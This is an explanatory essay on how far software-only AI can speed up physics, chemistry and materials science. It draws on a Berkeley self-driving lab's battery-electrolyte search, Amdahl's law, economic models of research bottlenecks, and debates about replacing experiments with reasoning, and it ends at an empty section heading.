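# Can AI that works only in software speed up the physical sciences?

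## What does it mean for AI to speed up a physical science?

The physical sciences, such as physics, chemistry and materials science, study matter and energy. Researchers in these fields rely heavily on theory and computation, but they settle most questions by making something and measuring it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built on large language models now do much of the work around experiments: they search the literature, suggest hypotheses, write code, run simulations and analyse data. How much this speeds up the sciences themselves is disputed, because powders must still be weighed out and samples still need just as long in the furnace.

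*Software-only AI* means a system that reads, reasons, codes, simulates and analyses data but cannot itself handle materials or instruments. This hardly limits it in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof against formal rules. But to confirm what a protein does, someone has to make it and test it in a living system, as Hall pointed out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026).

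### One search for a battery material

As a battery charges and discharges, ions (charged atoms) move between its two electrodes through a material called the electrolyte. Most lithium batteries use a liquid electrolyte, which can burn. Chemists have spent decades looking for a solid that conducts lithium ions well enough to replace it. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) lists the obstacles as fragmented data, simulations that transfer poorly from one material to another, and slow experiments.

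One such search ran in Berkeley, California, from 3 November to 26 December 2025. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, looked for lithium conductors among the chloride spinels, a family of crystals with a formula close to Li₂MCl₄, where M stands for one or more other metals. The 19 metals they allowed make 171 possible pairs, and each pair can be varied further by changing the proportions, adding a third metal or changing the heating temperature. Traces of water spoil many of these chlorides, so two robot arms mixed and heated the materials inside a sealed box full of nitrogen.

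Each sample went through the *research loop* once: form an idea, set up a test, run it, and analyse the result to choose the next idea.

| Stage of the loop | Step | Who or what did it | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Choosing the composition, sometimes the temperature | AI agents (people for 89 samples) | |
| Set-up | Dispensing the powders | Robots | 19 minutes |
| Set-up | Mixing | Robots | 20 minutes |
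| Run | Heating | Furnace | 21 hours |
| Run | Grinding, preparing the X-ray sample | Robots | 37 minutes |
| Run | Sealing the sample under film, X-ray measurement, conductivity measurement | People and instruments | |
| Analysis | Identifying the crystal phases, calculating the conductivity | Computation | |

An *AI agent* is a language model that is given a goal and tools, and plans and carries out many steps. The Berkeley agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. People designed the first 77 samples and added 12 more later; the agents proposed the other 263. One agent searched the results for oddities, guessed at a cause and designed an experiment to test the guess. Another looked for patterns across many samples and applied them to combinations that nobody had tried. After the 289th sample, this second agent had 40 suggestions to pick from each round, generated by a statistical model of the results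 so far.

For example, an early sample of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine was heated to 450 °C and conducted poorly, at 0.046 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). Its X-ray pattern had small leftover peaks. The agent took these as a sign that the ingredients had not fully reacted, and raised the temperature to 500 °C and then to 550 °C. A closely related composition then reached 0.144 mS/cm. A chemist would have reasoned in much the same way, and would also have had to run the furnace again to test each guess.

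Fei and colleagues identify heating as the *bottleneck*, the stage that sets the pace of the whole loop. They reduced the delay by running two furnaces, each of which could heat six samples at a time if all six needed the same schedule. Full furnaces working around the clock could have heated roughly 720 samples in 53 days. The campaign produced 352, so half-empty batches, hand work and stoppages probably slowed it considerably too. AI companies have since released stronger models than GPT-5, which might choose better recipes but wouldn't make a 21-hour heating step run any faster.

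Some of the agents' ideas were never tested. The agents often explained a difference in conductivity by the arrangement of metal atoms in the crystal, which the platform had no instrument to measure. Those explanations remained *candidates*, meaning molecules, materials, mechanisms or hypotheses that a person or a program has proposed but nobody has tested. *Validation* means finding out whether a candidate is right, by proof, simulation or physical experiment.

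Other sciences are held up at other steps in the loop, so the same software can save one field a great deal of time and another very little. Chemists can need months or years to synthesise a single complicated molecule (Coley, 2026, *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*). For a physicist who studies solids, the scarce resource may be a few hours at a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays (Smidt, 2026, *Physics Is Different*). At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, the bottleneck is sorting data. Its detectors register up to thirty million collisions a second, far more than anyone can store, and custom electronics keep about one in four thousand at the first cut. Physicists have used machine learning to help sort this data since the 1990s.

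### Software alone, software with people, software with robots

A headline about an AI discovery in chemistry can describe three quite different arrangements, and a single project can pass from one to another.

In *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (January 2024), Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported another search for solid electrolytes. They began with 32.6 million hypothetical crystals, generated by swapping elements in known structures. Machine-learning models picked out 589,609 as probably stable, and further filters reduced these to 23 candidates. Some of those filters used density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the properties of molecules and solids from quantum mechanics. All of this took under 80 hours on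 about a thousand rented virtual machines, before any laboratory work began.

People then tried to make four materials in the laboratory, three from the final list and one new form of a known compound, so the project became software directing human experimenters. Three of the attempts produced the same well-known form of lithium yttrium chloride. The fourth material, Na₂LiYCl₆, matched the predicted structure, but it conducted ions far less well than predicted. Its simulated conductivity was 0.12 mS/cm at room temperature. The team measured 0.0022 mS/cm at 100 °C, about fifty times less, although heat normally helps ions to move. The software had greatly shortened the list, but people still had to work through it at the usual speed and supply the know-how that a list leaves out. Coley, who has built both recipe-planning software and the machines to carry out its recipes, compares today's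 AI-written procedures to the classroom exercise of telling a robot how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The Berkeley project belongs to a third arrangement, software that controls robots. In a *self-driving laboratory*, an algorithm chooses the experiments and machines carry them out, with each result guiding the next choice. The Berkeley project came close to this. Fei and colleagues think full automation is feasible, but they left some steps to people for reasons of cost, robustness and flexibility. Robots can work through the night whether a person or an AI picks the recipes, so it is easy to credit the AI with gains that came from the robots. Connecting the machines has also been slow. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) reports that integrating a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months, and presents a common interface meant to cut this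 to hours or minutes.

Existing labels do not always distinguish these arrangements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses "agentic scientific system" for software that plans and executes computational research and need not interact with the physical world, and "self-driving laboratory" for systems that run physical experiments. But in its most ambitious category, the "AI Scientist", experiments can be physical or computational. Someone who reads that an AI Scientist has made a discovery still has to find out whether a physical experiment was done and, if so, who or what did it.

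### Four things that "faster" can mean

The simplest meaning is that particular tasks take less time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If their estimates are right, that is a real gain in working hours, but a chemist who finishes the data analysis by Tuesday may still have to wait until Friday for the next sample.

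AI can also produce more candidates. This kind of acceleration is already enormous, as the 32.6 million crystals show, and it is the easiest to achieve. Chen and colleagues themselves call it "relatively trivial" to generate a billion candidate materials. A longer list helps if the entries at the top are better than the ones researchers would have tried anyway. Otherwise it only adds to the candidates waiting to be tested. Hall reports that in a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

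A stricter measure counts validated discoveries per year or per dollar. A discovery is validated when somebody has tested the candidate and found it to be right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covers developments up to 2025, describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as still short. In a small example from Berkeley, Fei and colleagues counted a sample as a success if it conducted better than 0.05 mS/cm and consisted of more than 80% spinel, with no large unexplained peak in its X-ray pattern. None of the initial samples that people designed passed. Of the samples that the agents proposed, one of the first 75 passed (1.33%), as did four of the last 75 (5.33%). If five successes fell at random across those two groups, the later group would get at least four of them about 18% of the time. The agents may well have been learning, but these numbers are too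 small to establish it.

Coley argues for something close to this measure when he writes that autonomous laboratories should be judged by how well they accelerate learning, with "fewer dead ends", and not by how many experiments they perform. A laboratory can run ten times as many experiments without learning any faster if the extra experiments are uninformative.

Useful technology is a further step. A material can pass its test and still never go into a battery, because a battery maker also needs acceptable price, weight, stability and compatibility with the electrodes, all at once. Fei and colleagues single out two compositions from their campaign. One contains scandium, an element that Chen and colleagues had struck from their own list to keep costs down. The other seems to owe its conductivity to an impurity that the agents repeatedly tried and failed to remove. Both conduct well below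 the 1 mS/cm or so that battery developers commonly look for. None of this counts against the experiment, which optimised only for conductivity and crystal structure.

The following sections test each claim against the measure it concerns, so hours saved do not count as evidence of more discoveries, nor a list of predicted crystals as evidence of better batteries.

### What agents can do in late 2026, and what people expect of them

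By late 2026 an AI agent can take a computational project from a question to a written report. It searches the literature, writes, runs and debugs the code, inspects the output, and changes its plan when something fails. AI systems have also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. With a suitable interface, agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and liquid handlers (machines that dispense small volumes), and Anthropic says that in some cases they recover from hardware errors without help. Even so, Schwartz (2026) reports in *Claude-shaped science* that academic scientists who try the models in their own work often find that the experience falls short of the promise. Schwartz, a physicist, had more success after letting Anthropic's model Claude look for problems that suited it. This led to a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population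 genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but at first of little scientific interest, and specialists had to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

Expectations for AI over the next few years diverge widely. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published it. Among the responding staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, polled in August 2026, and adds that the two groups saw today's AI in much the same way. They differed more in what they got out of it. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared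 with 26% of the adults. Anthropic's staff work for a software company and have a stake in its success, which could both raise their forecasts for sciences that depend on laboratory equipment.

Scientists who already use AI are optimistic too. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study of academic ChatGPT users, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of respondents expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the figure comes from 250 respondents who imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and said whether AI would bring it sooner. An answer of "slightly sooner" would count towards the 98%, and none of the answers measures a speed-up that has already happened.

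The phrase "capable of a Nobel-level discovery" also doesn't specify which part of the work the AI would do. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. Smidt recounts that physicists first observed them in 2015, using a pair of detectors with four-kilometre arms. An AI that could have made Einstein's prediction would surely satisfy many of the people who answered yes, but physicists would still have had to build the detectors.

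## If thinking cost almost nothing, how much faster would research go?

Suppose an AI system did all the reading, reasoning, coding and analysis in a research project, far faster than people can and at almost no cost. The project would finish sooner, but how much sooner depends on how long the experiments take. Computer engineers use *Amdahl's law* to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, and the same formula works for a research project:

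S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 days of thinking and computing and 40 days of experiments. If AI makes the thinking and computing 100 times faster, the 60 days shrink to 0.6. The experiments still take 40 days, so the project takes 40.6 days, which is about 2.5 times faster than before. An AI a million times faster than people would save only about another half a day. As long as the experiments take 40 days, even a more intelligent AI can't make the project more than 2.5 times faster.

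Faster experiments would now help a great deal. If the team also halves the experimental time, the project takes 20.6 days, about 4.9 times faster than the original. Without the AI, halving the experimental time would have cut the project from 100 days to 80, making it only 1.25 times faster.

| Thinking as a share of the project | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time | Thinking 100 times faster, experiments twice as fast |
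|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 4.9 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times | 16.9 times |

### How much of science is thinking?

The share differs a lot between fields. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy sorts research bottlenecks into five types: deep intelligence (insight and theory); routine labour (such as cleaning data and writing simple code); experiments and data; infrastructure and capital; and verification (from peer review to the safety certification of aircraft). AI mostly speeds up insight and routine labour, and helps with some of the experimental work and verification.

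Duraisamy suggests that insight and routine work might make up 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. In commercial aviation, AI might be able to address 30% of the bottleneck, which gives a speed-up of at most 1.4 times, because manufacturers still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace whole fleets. Drugs and materials probably fall somewhere in between, though Duraisamy gives no number for them. Both percentages are guesses meant to illustrate the arithmetic. A later result does support the optimism about mathematics. AI has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for 87 years, as the economist Noah Smith recounts in the newsletter Noahpinion.

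It can also be hard to tell which type a problem is. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, can predict in seconds a shape that could once take a doctoral student an entire thesis to work out. Its speed comes from software, but it learned from structures that experimenters had already determined, which Duraisamy estimates took roughly 100,000 PhD-years. In a field without such data, the same kind of software would have had much less to learn from.

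### Amodei's five limits on intelligence

The best-known optimistic attempt to think this through is Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", by analogy with the returns to labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a research project may gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. Amodei lists five things that could limit a project.

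One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are also intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small measurement errors grow so fast that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can now. Humans impose constraints too, including the law on clinical trials and their reluctance to change their habits. Finally, physical laws set limits that intelligence can't remove, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

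Amdahl's law describes the effect of slow experiments well, but it is less useful when data are missing, which can stop a project altogether. A theorist who finishes a calculation in a second may still wait twenty years for the accelerator needed to test it.

Despite this list, Amodei predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He did so partly because his essay assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run. Amodei stresses that the most common misunderstanding of his argument is to treat AI as merely a tool for analysing data. His prediction is therefore about software that directs people and robots, and we can't use it to estimate what software would achieve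 if laboratories carried on as before.

Amodei also argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and Amodei thinks that a large supply of brilliant researchers could make them ten times as often. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. The projects behind these discoveries were often small and cheap. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

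If experiments took as long as they do now and ran one after another, Amdahl's law would allow a tenfold speed-up only where they account for a tenth of the total time or less. Amodei's essay avoids this limit mainly by assuming that many projects run side by side. That explains why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although both mean going at least a hundred times faster. Five to ten years leaves time to run an experiment, learn from it and try again, while a single year would require too many things to work at the first attempt.

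The historical evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. A 25-year delay might mean that nobody had the right idea, or that the idea was of little use until other tools had improved. Several discoveries on Amodei's list, including new kinds of microscope and cheap gene sequencing, are instruments and laboratory methods that people had to build and refine. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* accepts the goal but concludes that reaching it would take much faster experiments and better datasets. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo objects to Amodei's later remark that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier.

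Anthropic now says the early stages of this compression are visible. Its examples are new mathematical proofs, computational analyses that used to need whole teams, and relationships between genes that biologists have found in datasets of millions of cells. These are real gains, but they all come from the part of research that a computer can do.

### When one task can't replace another

Economists have been working on much the same problem for longer. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat research as a collection of tasks and ask how far more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When it can't do so easily, the tasks are *complements*, and the scarcest one ends up setting the pace. With just two tasks, thinking and experimenting, their formula looks like this:

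R = [a × T^θ + (1 − a) × E^θ]^(1/θ)

R is the rate of progress, T is the amount of thinking, E is the amount of experimenting, and a is the weight on thinking. The exponent θ (theta) reflects how easily thinking and experimenting can replace each other. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because that ease stays the same however much of each there is.

Suppose T and E both start at 1 and thinking has a weight of 0.6, as in the 100-day project. AI then multiplies the amount of thinking by 100, while the amount of experimenting stays the same.

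| How far thinking can stand in for experiments | θ | Progress with 100 times the thinking | Progress with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −∞ | 1 time (no gain) | 1 time (no gain) |
| Poorly | −1 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Fairly well | 0 | 16 times | no ceiling |
| Perfectly | 1 | 60 times | no ceiling |

The AI is equally good in every row, yet the result ranges from no gain to sixtyfold. A laboratory whose furnaces already run around the clock is close to the top row, because extra ideas would only wait in the queue. In the second row, which is Amdahl's law, a team uses the time it saves on thinking to run experiments for its next project. Once θ reaches zero, the speedup has no ceiling, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments.

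Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives some evidence about which row describes real research. He relies on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and estimated θ to be below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. That would put most research near Amdahl's law. But the study got its estimates by comparing combinations of people, and a slow experiment may hold back a fast computer in a different way from how a poor collaborator holds back a good one. Jones also gives an example from economics. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take a person a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

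Jones's model accounts for money, which Amdahl's law leaves out. About a third of research and development spending goes on things other than labour. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the laboratory could stop spending that third of its budget on machines and buy 50% more of the remaining human work. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, and the telescopes, centrifuges and buildings stay as they are, Jones's figure drops to 1.44.

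The gains are much larger when AI takes over work that people now do. With a perfect AI, automating a quarter of human research tasks would speed up research at most fourfold, automating about half would allow a tenfold speed-up, and automating 90% would allow 225-fold. These limits are too high for laboratory science, because they assume that existing machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators, also become infinitely productive. Even so, the range of tasks an AI can do seems to matter more than how well it does each one. A chemistry laboratory, for example, might gain more from an AI that could weigh out powders as well as a technician than from one that was twice as intelligent.

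Economic history offers some support for this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, asked what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines for tasks they had already automated. They calculate that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic", so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

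Their forecasts depend heavily on how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes another illustrative calculation by Charles Jones. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by just 19%.

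AI has already begun to do some of the tasks that are weak links in these accounts. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which hypothesis to test. In the Berkeley search for battery materials, AI agents made that decision for most of the samples.

### Does intelligence itself have diminishing returns?

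Some people doubt that, beyond a certain point, more intelligence would even make an AI better at thinking. Noahpinion collects several versions of this argument. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", since more polishing hardly matters once a ball is nearly spherical. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many real-world tasks, chance causes much of the error and skilled people already perform close to the best possible level. Clifford Sosin argues that intelligence is limited by contact with reality, so a smarter reasoner gets better at filling the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts.

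The usual reply is that people differ greatly in ability even though their brains are similar. Human brains are all about the same size and run on roughly 20 watts, yet a few scientists solve problems that defeat nearly everyone else. If small differences between brains matter this much, it would be a strange coincidence if the best human brain were just below the ceiling, and a data centre has none of the brain's limits on size or power. A critic on the forum LessWrong makes a related complaint in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, saying that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years, without arguing why progress would stop there. Amodei does address this in a footnote, where he writes that powerful AI will probably help to build even more powerful AI, but that diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than people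 imagine.

Nobody knows how quickly AI's ability will grow with computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the effective computing power available for AI, counting better hardware, more spending and more efficient methods, grows about tenfold a year. Progress will be steady if each new step in ability needs ten times more computing power than the last, but explosive if ability grows in proportion to computing power. The paper adds that friction usually flattens this kind of growth eventually in natural systems, though nobody can say when that would happen to AI.

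The variation among people is a good reason to doubt that the best scientists are near the limit of what any mind could do, but a much weaker reason to expect fast laboratories. An AI far better than any living chemist would still have to wait for each furnace run, and its advantage would be needing fewer runs. How many fewer depends on how much can be learned from existing data, and Sosin's objection is strongest on this point. Smith thinks AI could bring large gains even if its intelligence levels off, because people can run as many copies as they have computers for, and because it can find patterns too diffuse for a human mind to hold. Finding those patterns would require large amounts of measurement data.

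### Why the ceiling can move

The ceiling of 2.5 in the first example assumes that the experiments will still take 40 days, but they might get shorter. Once AI has cut the thinking to 0.6 days, experiments take up more than 98% of the project, so anyone who wants it to go faster has a strong reason to speed them up. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for spreading innovation across all tasks, when in practice companies would aim it at the bottlenecks. Coey adds that numbers fitted to the past 40 years may not hold once AI changes how scientists look for ideas.

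Amodei makes a similar distinction between the short run and the long run. At first other factors limit what intelligence can achieve, but later it can find ways round them, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a test on animals. Avoiding an experiment helps as much as speeding one up. If better reasoning lets the team skip half of its 40 days in the laboratory, the project takes 20.6 days, the same as if the equipment had become twice as fast. Aghion and colleagues model cognitive and physical tasks separately. In their model, physical work also accelerates without limit if growing intelligence keeps improving it, but not if physical laws impose a maximum. They note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations, which the laws of thermodynamics constrain, have improved only modestly.

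New tools can create work as well as save it. Benjamin Jones, citing the economist Bronwyn Hall, gives the example of particle physics, where computers have transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the research.

Instant thinking speeds up a project less if some of the thinking already happens during experiments. Many scientists, for example, analyse one sample while the next is in the furnace. If 20 of the 60 thinking days in the 100-day project overlap with experiments, the project takes 80 days to begin with, and instant thinking cuts it to 40. That is a speed-up of 2, compared with the 2.5 that Amdahl's law gives if thinking and experiments never overlap.

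Running experiments side by side has the opposite effect. Suppose the 40 laboratory days consist of ten four-day experiments. If none depends on the others, and the laboratory has enough equipment, it can run all ten at once. The project then takes 4.6 days, about 22 times faster than the original. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, they take 40 days however much equipment there is.

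The Berkeley search had some of both. Its furnaces had room for roughly 720 samples in 53 days, but each experiment took 21 hours, so a chain in which each recipe depended on the previous result could have had no more than about 60 experiments. Buying more furnaces would increase the number of samples but not the maximum length of the chain. More intelligence could make better use of each experiment in the chain, and it might also show that some samples could be run without waiting for the results of others.

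Faster thinking also changes which projects people attempt. Suppose a laboratory alternates between experimental projects that are 60% thinking and computational projects that are 90% thinking, each taking 100 days. With thinking 100 times faster, they take 40.6 days and 10.9 days. If the laboratory keeps alternating, it finishes about four times as many projects in the same time. If it switches to only computational projects, it finishes about nine times as many. Schwartz did something like this by letting Claude look for problems that suited it. Amdahl's law only compares the same project before and after a speedup, so it also misses projects that nobody would have started before because the analysis would have taken years.

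Counting projects can mislead, though. A solid-state battery needs an electrolyte, two electrodes and a way to manufacture them together, so ten more computational studies of the electrolyte won't help if the electrodes are missing. Benjamin Jones describes a similar "double bottleneck" in the economy as a whole, where slow tasks hold back each research field and slow fields hold back overall productivity. Good projects may also become scarcer over time. If researchers take the easiest discoveries first, AI will use those up sooner. Aghion and colleagues compare the search for ideas to fishing, where AI might make the fishermen better at their work without changing what is in the pond.

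## Can better reasoning make do with fewer experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a sufficiently intelligent AI could skip a great many of the experiments that people now run. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. One objection is that such an AI would be stuck waiting for laboratory results. They answer it in the book's online supplement, on a page called *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

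They accept that very fast minds would often have to wait, but they list six ways thinking could replace some of the waiting. The table shows what each might look like in the Berkeley search for battery materials.

| Substitution | A hypothetical version for the battery search |
|---|---|
| Read the answer from old data | Predict the best recipe from measurements already published |
| Find a faster test | Judge from the first hour of heating whether the powders will react fully |
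| Run many unreliable tests in parallel | Heat hundreds of tiny samples and measure each one roughly |
| Combine tests | Change the metals, proportions and temperature together, then separate their effects by calculation |
| Build faster apparatus | Invent a way to make the material in minutes |
| Design for several possible outcomes | Design a battery that works with any of several electrolytes |

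### What Einstein had, and what the eclipse added

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. They argue that the evidence available in 1915 already showed that the theory was correct, so physicists lost little by waiting for the eclipse measurements of 1919.

Einstein began with an old observation, that all objects fall at the same rate if air doesn't slow them. In 1907 he concluded that a person in a small closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration, an idea called the *equivalence principle*. It implies that gravity bends light, because a light beam crossing an accelerating box would seem to curve. Einstein also had his special theory of relativity, an existing mathematics of curved spaces, and an unexplained measurement of Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury passes closest to the Sun shifts slightly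 with each orbit. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this shift per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but astronomers had measured about 45 more, give or take 5.

In November 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory added 43 arcseconds per century to the predicted precession of Mercury's orbit, matching the discrepancy astronomers had already measured. *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) notes that the theory had no adjustable constants, so he could not have tuned it to get this result. Mercury's orbit is therefore strong evidence for the theory even though the measurements were old. Yudkowsky and Soares call the rule that only new observations count a "crutch" for scientists prone to hindsight bias and cheating, and in this case their criticism is reasonable.

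But the same evidence had also led Einstein to wrong answers. His 1911 prediction for the bending of light was half the final value. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft of the theory on Mercury. They first got 1,821 arcseconds because they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large. The corrected figure was only 18. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe how Einstein kept quiet about this result and worked on the draft for another two years, which they consider "perfectly rational". An AI would probably have caught the error in the Sun's mass immediately. It might also have reached the final theory sooner, but an experiment could have helped too. Astronomers tried to measure the bending of light at eclipses in 1912 and 1914 but got no usable results. A good measurement in 1914 would have shown Einstein that light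 bends twice as much as he expected.

In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun from Sobral in Brazil and from Principe, an island off West Africa. They wanted to test three predictions of how much the Sun would bend starlight: not at all, by 0.87 arcseconds (if gravity acts on light but space is not curved), or by Einstein's 1.75 arcseconds. According to *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019), one Sobral telescope gave 1.98 ± 0.16 and Principe gave 1.61 ± 0.40. A second Sobral telescope gave 0.93, but the astronomers rejected its plates as defective. The bending of starlight had played no part in the Mercury calculation, so the eclipse was a separate test of Einstein's theory. A separate test mattered because other physicists had explanations of Mercury's orbit that did not use general relativity.

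Yudkowsky and Soares say the test took eight years, which is right only if you count from the mistaken prediction of 1911. It took three and a half years from the finished theory. Their claim that the wait blocked no real progress is fairly well supported, since Karl Schwarzschild had found an exact solution of Einstein's equations by January 1916. Their suggestions for a faster test, observing the effects of black holes or comparing clocks on satellites, are much weaker because nobody in 1915 had the equipment for either.

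### When several theories fit the same data

In a short story, Yudkowsky made the much bolder claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued in an essay that this is wrong, or at least misleading.

Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other, but so weakly that in ten seconds each would move only about a nanometre. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. When the apples fall side by side, they accelerate downwards at the same rate and don't visibly move towards each other, which, taken alone, looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To measure the attraction between masses in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a delicate balance, lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms and a case to keep out draughts.

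The video fits many other theories. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, for example, and Einstein's equivalence principle implies that no observation inside a small enough room could rule that out. Even if the AI guessed that masses attract, it could not tell from three frames whether the force weakens with the square or the cube of distance.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why thinking harder wouldn't help. For two theories A and B:

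odds of A over B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

If both theories make the data equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The choice between them then depends on the earlier odds, which a reasoner might base on how simple each theory is.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign that the Earth was moving through the ether, the medium then thought to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to hide their motion. Einstein's special relativity explained the same result without an ether. Simplicity was a good guide for choosing between these two theories, but it is much less reliable for explaining the behavior of a protein or an impure powder.

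Experiments with small neural networks illustrate the same problem. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one set of solar systems to another. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got better results by building in a few general assumptions, such as treating space as continuous. With a long memory of past positions, their network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton had. Both descriptions fit the orbits equally well, and the researchers' assumptions determined which one the network learned.

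titotal readily grants that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did from the same experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about relativity relies on centuries of careful astronomy, so it survives most of titotal's objections. What remains in dispute is how often the data needed to answer a question have already been collected.

Gravity is an unusually favourable case, because one law applies everywhere and astronomers had already measured its effects on a planet. The conductivity of a chloride powder, by contrast, depends on traces of water, leftover ingredients and how long the powder spent in the furnace. A chemist who knew every law of physics would still need to find out what was in that particular powder. Computing from those laws can fill some gaps, but it takes computer time. Biology depends even more on accidents of history, since the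 proteins that evolution happened to produce can't be worked out from the laws of physics. Outside physics, the best precedent for getting answers from old data is AlphaFold, which learned from an unusually large stock of measured structures.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

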